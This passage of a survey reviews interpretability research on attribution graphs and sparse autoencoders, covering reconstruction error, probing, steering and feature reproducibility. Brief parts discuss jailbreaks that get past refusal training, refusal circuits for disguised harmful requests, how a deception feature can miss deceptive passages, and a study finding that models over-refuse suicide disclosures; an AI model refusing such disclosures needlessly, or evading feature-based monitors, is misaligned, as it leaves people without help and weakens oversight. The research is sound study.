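Contrary to prediction, activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Many of the edits that did work were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

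### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute model without error nodes. In the 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they counted only those that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent in the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent in Claude.

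Two scores describe how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of input to important nodes that does not come directly from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt. If error nodes supply 20 per cent of the input at each step, 64 per cent of the influence is traceable after two steps. One sample graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39 per cent of the influence on its output began in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

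Error nodes can also hide important parts of a computation. When Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see refusal features but couldn't trace what had activated them.

The connections that do appear in the graphs predict the original model's behavior fairly well. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Some of that agreement follows from the method, because direct effects are almost certain to match. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same edits in the substitute and original models, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

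### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention makes the calculation linear but leaves a large part of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph correctly shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier mention, but it omits the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that name because it followed "Aunt".

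Attention, the missing part, changed the result of an experiment on the disguised bomb request. Claude usually refused at the start of a new sentence, so the researchers switched off the features for new sentences. Claude then refused more directly if attention was frozen, but kept complying if attention could change.

One possible solution is to explain attention through pairs of features. Before a head converts its comparisons into weights, its score for tokens *a* and *b* is the dot product of a query and a key. If each activation is a sum of features, then, leaving out offsets, errors and rescaling, the score is

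$$(W_Q h_a)\cdot(W_K h_b) = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{a}\, z_j^{b}\,(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)$$

Each term measures how much one feature at *a* and one at *b* together raise or lower the attention between the tokens. In the Aunt Sally example, an important pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". But if each token has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs to check for a single head, and several heads may contribute.

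*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that most attention connections have no effect. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. This makes it much easier to see which heads carry a connection, though not why those heads attend where they do. The explanation also describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

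### Open tools and newer uses

Outside researchers can now build attribution graphs on open models using the free library presented in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), either directly or through the website Neuronpedia. The library requires trained transcoders, and training them can take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for the 9B model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for this training.

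Interpreting the graphs by hand is another bottleneck. *ADAG* automates it by grouping units according to what influences them and what they contribute to the output, then having a language model describe each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) also automates the grouping. Automation makes it practical to study more prompts, but researchers still need to test plausible descriptions of the groups in the original model.

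Other work changes what the graphs represent. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images, and human experts work out the final circuits. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) maps only the differences between a reasoning model and its base model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from neurons, which challenges the need for transcoders.

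*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) tests whether sound and faulty reasoning steps produce graphs with different structures. Such differences could help detect mistakes even if nobody had identified the circuit that caused them.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026) examined how models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Refusing to engage can itself be unsafe in this setting. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21 to 28 per cent of disclosures, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B with about 10 to 19 per cent.

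Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. Their results suggest that the same direction may also cause models to refuse to engage with disclosures about suicide or self-harm. Ablating it made the models engage more often, but in several cases their replies became riskier by the study's measure. Instructions developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies.

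The study also used attribution graphs. A language model labelled the influential features and grouped them into concepts across many replies. The graphs supplemented the causal evidence, which came from editing the refusal direction. That direction can explain why a model declines to engage, but the quality of a reply also depends on what the model does once it engages.

### Testing the connections

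To show that features form a circuit, researchers have to establish how the features depend on each other. They can't do this just by editing single features and measuring the effect on the output. Suppose features A and B both have strength 1. In one network, B copies A and the output is 2B. In another, B does not depend on A and the output is 2 × A × B. Ablating either feature reduces the output from 2 to 0 in both networks, although only the first contains a path from A through B to the output.

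Two further measurements distinguish them. Removing A lowers B to 0 in the first network but leaves it at 1 in the second. If a researcher then sets B to 1 without restoring A, the output returns to 2 in the first network but remains 0 in the second. The California swap resembles this second measurement because it sets the middle step directly and then checks the answer.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat calculated connections as a guide to which dependencies to test, not as proof that those dependencies exist. They also ask researchers to show what SAE features add compared with other units, such as neurons or attention heads. Researchers should also report how much of the behaviour a circuit covers, since a path can be real and still account for only a fifth of the performance.

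An attribution graph also needs testing on new prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The same mechanism can therefore involve different features on different prompts, so researchers can't assume that a graph for one prompt describes a general circuit.

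## SAE features against simpler methods on set tasks

Comparing SAE features with simpler methods on a task with a measurable result is a more direct way to judge them than tracing circuits. Researchers have mostly used two such tasks, detecting a concept named in advance and steering a model towards one. Simpler methods have outperformed SAEs in most of these comparisons.

### Detecting a known concept

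For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The questions included whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a tweet is happy. Most experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, taken at the last token of each text.

To build an SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. Five baseline methods used the original activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

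With so many methods, an SAE probe was bound to score best on some test set by luck. So Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve the results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded only that method's test score. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

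They had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs has less room to overfit. They tried four:

- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- class imbalance, with positive examples making up anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the data
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- shifted data, where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

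SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions, and on shifted data they often did worse than logistic regression. One failure involved a single feature whose meaning was clear but narrower than the task required. It detected "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

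SAE probes also won less often against a stronger baseline. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over all the tokens. On 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat last-token baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for last-token SAE probes. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7 per cent. Kantamneni and Engels had been more optimistic about SAE probes in an earlier post, but later added a note to it saying that their results had become "substantially more negative".

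### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task closer to safety work, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak (text that gets past a model's refusal training) made the model comply.

The training set contained harmful requests, some with jailbreaks attached, and harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous question. For the shifted test set, the team used different datasets, jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

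An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, with an AUC of about 0.999 even on the shifted set. No single SAE feature could fit the training set, but probes on about 20 features could. These probes also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the shifted set. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

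Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction error. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on the shifted set. The remaining explanations are harder to separate. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of the concepts that make up harmful intent. The SAE may also have represented misleading cues as clearly as the relevant ones.

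The comparison was not entirely fair to the SAE, because the team had first used SAE features to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might also have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on the shifted set.

After these results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They turned to comparing models, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting reasoning models. The probing result alone would not have persuaded them. They also cited negative results from other groups, known faults in SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes, and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They still expected SAEs to help with debugging puzzling model behaviour.

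### Steering towards a requested concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detection and steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept. For steering, each method had to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

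$$S = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing in the concept if the text becomes nonsense.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
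| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAE's weakness at detection came from poor labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, so the test seems to depend heavily on vocabulary.

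Choosing the feature this way did not improve steering. The split between detection and steering was sharper for the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. In steering, SAEs and difference-in-means also differed much less from each other than either did from prompting. AxBench is therefore evidence against most steering by activation edits, not only against SAEs.

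### Choosing features by what they do

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, but steering depends on how the feature changes the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored these two properties separately. They found that features that made the model produce the tokens they were supposed to promote were significantly better for steering, while features that only responded to those tokens were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it.

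Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combined an output test of this kind with better labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched features to the tags their activity predicted. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. Leaving out the output test made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from the matching.

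The comparison with LoRA favours SAE steering, because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, probably because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the features and tags that matched best, which made the task easier than steering towards whatever concept a user requests. Their better evidence is that SAE steering nearly equalled prompting on the same tags when rated for including the concept. Even so, they describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for production.

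### Steering the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score combines the share of answers in the right language with a rating of their relevance. Difference-in-means on the raw activations scored 84.5 out of 100, and editing language-specific neurons scored 80.1. Prompting scored about 67, but the prompts were single instructions such as "Respond in German", whereas Wu and colleagues had a language model write theirs. Difference-in-means computed from SAE features scored 42.3.

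The SAE may not have caused the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the best raw edit was at layer 20 and the best SAE edit at layer 25, and that public SAEs existed for only five layers. Depth can matter a great deal. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7 per cent of the features at layer 20 needed a stronger edit than any the researchers tried, compared with 46 per cent at layer 36.

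The difference in layers probably does not explain the whole gap, though. One of the five SAEs was at layer 20, and it did no better than the layer 25 SAE at the strengths Gurgurov and colleagues tried.

Comparing the two edits at the same layer would be informative because they are closely related. As with the refusal direction, the raw difference-in-means equals the SAE features' contributions plus a difference in reconstruction error. Apart from a difference in length, the SAE edit therefore adds the same direction minus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE trained on little Japanese could leave much of the Japanese direction in its error. This would fit the uneven results. The SAE edit scored 85.4 for Chinese but 10.0 for Japanese, while the raw edit scored 97.6 and 84.6. Gurgurov and colleagues also suggest reconstruction error and limited training data as possible causes.

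### Why better reconstruction did not help much

Designers of new SAEs usually try to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. SAEBench, a set of tests by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, checks whether this improves anything else. It measures how well a feature's label predicts when the feature is active, how well a few features detect a known concept, whether an edit changes one concept without disturbing others, and whether removing features makes a model forget chosen knowledge. Lower reconstruction error did not reliably improve scores on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts better.

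Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on their probing datasets. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They suggest in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

One reason is that squared error gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose one entry of an activation has a variance of 99 and a second entry, which carries the concept, has a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs only the first entry explains 99 per cent of the variance but loses the concept. A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong features. On artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

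Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from less sparse SAEs, which have more active features per token. Designers favour fewer active features because a short list is easier to read.

### Discovering concepts nobody has named

All of these comparisons start with a known concept. Peng and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs should not be expected to excel at such tasks. Researchers can collect labelled examples of the concept and train a method specifically to detect or steer it, so an SAE trained without labels starts at a disadvantage.

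When researchers are trying to discover unknown concepts, they have no labelled examples to train a probe on, but an SAE still gives them thousands of candidates to inspect. Peng and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected concepts that bias a model's answers, or for patterns in text that predict health outcomes. On this view, the negative results are correct but are weak evidence about how well SAEs work for discovery, the use that suits them best.

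Some evidence for this view, such as the question-mark feature at Google DeepMind, comes from studies in which SAEs lost to simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another feature led them to sentences wrongly labelled as correct in a standard grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 examples from that dataset, they disagreed with a quarter of the labels.

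In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to generate hypotheses about which properties of a text predict a measured outcome, such as the number of clicks a headline receives. They trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts, selected the features that predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. These descriptions were the hypotheses. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the competing methods.

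Simpler methods can also lead to discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found both dataset flaws again with ordinary logistic regression. To find the punctuation cue, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it responded most. But an SAE separates cues that a single classifier would blend together. In an online discussion with Marks, the lead researcher on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, one of the DeepMind researchers agreed that SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses. The researcher doubted that they beat alternatives that need neither access to a model's activations nor expensive training.

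Marks sees more value in a third kind of task, in which researchers know about an unwanted cue but have no labelled data that isolates it. The classifier that distinguished professors from nurses was an example. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well there, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

These discoveries are also mostly about data. Smith and colleagues note that researchers can look for flaws in a dataset using an SAE from a different model than the one they plan to study. Finding that surprising headlines get more clicks would be useful even if no language model relied on the feature that revealed it.

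### What a win or a loss can show

Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, takes SAEs' poor probing results as a sign that they may not capture the concepts a model uses. Marks disagrees and thinks even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better probes. Suppose harmful intent depends on 50 real features, including ones for fraud, weapons and stalking. A probe limited to 20 of them would miss some harmful requests. It would therefore do worse than a probe on the whole activation, which could draw on all 50, even though every SAE feature was real.

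In reply to Marks, the DeepMind researchers argued that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. They would have accepted a narrow loss, but a large one suggests either that the SAE missed the concept of harmful intent or that the model has no single such concept. Either would make SAEs less useful for this task, but only the first is a fault in the SAE.

The result also depends on what the probe has to predict. A reader of the DeepMind report suggested using probes to predict the model's own behaviour instead of a dataset's labels. Yeo and colleagues' probe on refusal features did better than an ordinary probe on roughly this task.

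Even if SAE features beat simpler methods on a task, that would not show that the model uses those features. The punctuation feature helped to identify AI-written text because of an accident in the dataset, which is not evidence of how the model judges authorship. Even models with random weights have features that track properties of the text. Better results at steering would be stronger evidence, though the edit could still work through a path that the model does not normally use.

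## Whether SAEs recover the model's own units

A feature can help with a task without being a basic unit of the model. Researchers have studied whether SAE features are basic units by retraining SAEs, varying dictionary size, and working out mathematically when only one dictionary fits the data.

### Changing only the random seed

If an SAE's features were the model's own units, SAEs that start training from different random weights should learn the same features, perhaps in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights.

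They then paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

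Shared features had better labelling scores on average, but many unmatched features also had accurate labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

The overlap was also greater for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Longer training increased it, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between SAEs in that collection may partly reflect the shared seed.

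### Unstable features in a stable space

When a feature does not reappear in a newly trained SAE, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activations or may have divided it differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's.

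About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps partly because the test ignored the encoder and the dictionaries were smaller.

The unstable features were less important than the stable ones. They were active less than half as often, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing them from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

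Taken together, the unstable features from different runs occupied similar parts of activation space. This can happen even when no individual features match. For example, a dictionary of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) covers the same three-dimensional space as one of (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). But no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7.

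Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs found them in nearly every run. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the features that SAEs learned for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The artificial data show that crowding into a small subspace can cause instability, but not that it causes most of the instability in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively filled about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and the stable ones about 80 per cent. Two subspaces that large would overlap considerably even by chance.

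Unlike labelling scores, reproducibility did distinguish a trained model from a random one. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

### More data

More training data makes features more reproducible, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

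An SAE's performance levels off while its features are still changing. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. Reconstructions from the smaller runs preserved the model's predictions almost as well, and most other scores did not improve consistently with more data. The table shows the percentage of features in Gemma 2 2B that matched the 500-million-token version, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a match.

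| Training tokens | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 41.1 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 47.3 | 28.9 |

Two SAEs can therefore perform about equally well with few features in common. These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues give three matched pairs as examples, and in two of those pairs the features have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights.

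### Splitting and absorption

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. A small SAE may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting does little harm if researchers can find all the resulting features.

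Feature absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". This feature was about five times as strong as the general one usually was, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general one usually did.

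Ablating the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Ablation had little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. The first-letter information was in the activation but missing from the feature labeled as representing it.

This happens because training rewards sparsity. Merging two features that occur together lowers the L1 penalty or, in a TopK SAE, frees one of the *k* slots for another feature. Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can leave the general feature off without losing accuracy.

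Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature is active only if another is. In a toy experiment, an SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one of them depended on another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. A feature for deception could likewise fail to activate on some deceptive passages, and reading the passages that do activate it would not reveal the ones it misses.

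### Why no dictionary size is canonical

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that some dictionary size would give the right features. The paper defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of parts that cannot be divided further. It tests completeness and indivisibility, mainly on SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features.

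Researchers tested completeness by copying features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so they supplied information it had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in an SAE with 768 features.

Larger dictionaries miss less but tend to combine concepts into single features. An SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which would be active for a blue square. With nine features, it could have one for every combination, which the sparsity penalty favours because only one feature needs to be active at a time.

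Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that many features in large SAEs are compounds, but the parts are not necessarily the model's units either. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the researchers did not test whether GPT-2 computes with the parts. They studied two models and no very large SAEs. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

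### What SAEs leave out

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that larger dictionaries would eventually capture the information SAEs miss. The evidence is the SAEs' reconstruction error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

They used linear regression to predict the error from the original activation. This explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the SAE. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably includes features that the smaller SAEs had not learned. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers when they increased the dictionary size and kept the number of active features about the same.

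The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to label. Yet both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part does matter to the model. The prediction that the nonlinear part would stay constant in much larger SAEs is an extrapolation.

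Concepts that need more than one dimension cause a different problem. Engels used SAEs to find that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. An SAE can reconstruct such a circle, but only by using several features. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point on the circle without negative strengths. Rotating all three by 60 degrees works equally well, but none of the new directions has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any of the old ones. The circle may well be one of the model's units, but the three directions are only one way of dividing it.

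### When the true dictionary can be recovered

Mathematicians have proved that a sparse dictionary can be unique under certain conditions. Suppose every activation is exactly *h* = *Az*, where the columns of *A* are the true directions and the code *z* has at most *K* non-zero entries. The directions must be distinct enough that, for some positive constant γ,

$$\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v\rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

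This guarantees that an activation has only one code. If two codes gave the same activation, their difference *v* would have at most 2*K* non-zero entries and *Av* would be zero, so *v* would also be zero and the two codes would be the same. The data must also contain enough combinations of features at enough different strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary with the same size and the same *K* can describe the data exactly, except one with the same entries in a different order.

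Training may not find the dictionary even if it is unique. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data approach the same features if four conditions hold. The SAEs must have the same objective, the samples must represent the same data, training must come close to the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique. Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local optima where training can end, so the third condition is doubtful. Even if all four held, the solution with the lowest loss may not be the true dictionary, as absorption shows.

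Researchers can measure recovery directly on artificial data. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of 128 known features with 20 active features per input but only 23.4 per cent with 50. Chen and colleagues' own method, which sets target frequencies for groups of features, recovered all 128 when the targets covered the true frequencies and 3.9 per cent when they did not. Recovery depended on these settings, and nobody knows the right ones for a real language model.

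Each SAE design also assumes something about how concepts are arranged. A ReLU feature is active wherever its encoder's score is above zero, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If a model stored temperature along one direction, a single ReLU feature could mark everything above a certain temperature but could not pick out "lukewarm" without also being active on "hot". TopK assumes that every token needs the same number of features. BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing the total across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens. If the model's concepts do not fit the assumption, an SAE can reconstruct them well and still split them into features that don't match the model's own units.

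### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that most of these failures are what one should expect from SAEs that are too small or too sparse. In their theory, representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features, and larger SAEs recover more and more of that set. (Peng also led the position paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts.)

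The conditions for uniqueness above also imply a stronger result. No dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer active features per input than the atomic one, and any dictionary that does so with fewer entries must sometimes use at least twice as many active features as the atomic one.

They illustrate the reason with the example of someone whose window overlooks a tree beside a pavement. A single word for the pair would save effort until the person had to describe a tree on its own, which would take that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words are more efficient if the two sometimes occur apart.

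Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, so Peng and colleagues also prove what a smaller dictionary recovers. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the *m* most common. A dictionary of size *m* approximately recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant. As *m* grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. The proof assumes that the SAE has the right number of active features, that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. A further theorem covers hierarchies, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent. There it guarantees that the SAE's features are active on nearly the right inputs, though their directions may differ.

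The guarantee is weak because, if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered. SAEs did much better than the guarantee in the researchers' simulations.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on SAEs trained on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which other programs use for tasks such as search. The SAEs had 512 to 131,072 features.

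The researchers predicted that many features in a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73 per cent of the directions for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for the other model had a match in each of the five larger SAEs, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

They also expected SAEs trained on different texts to share features, since some atoms would be common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched, even when only one SAE was trained on Wikipedia-based datasets. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data, the figure was usually near zero and never above 15 per cent.

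The last prediction was that large SAEs would recover both parent and child features, contrary to the usual view that broad features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. At every level of the hierarchies tested (word beginnings, places and biological species), average recovery was best in the two largest sizes. The table shows how often the Gemini feature for words beginning with "a" was active on words with three particular beginnings.

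| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The general feature broke up in the medium-sized SAE and returned in the largest. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms. A very small SAE has room for only one feature for the whole family. A medium-sized one does best by combining the parent with each child, so no single feature covers every case. A large one has room for the parent and the children separately. By this explanation, the Einstein feature is also a molecule.

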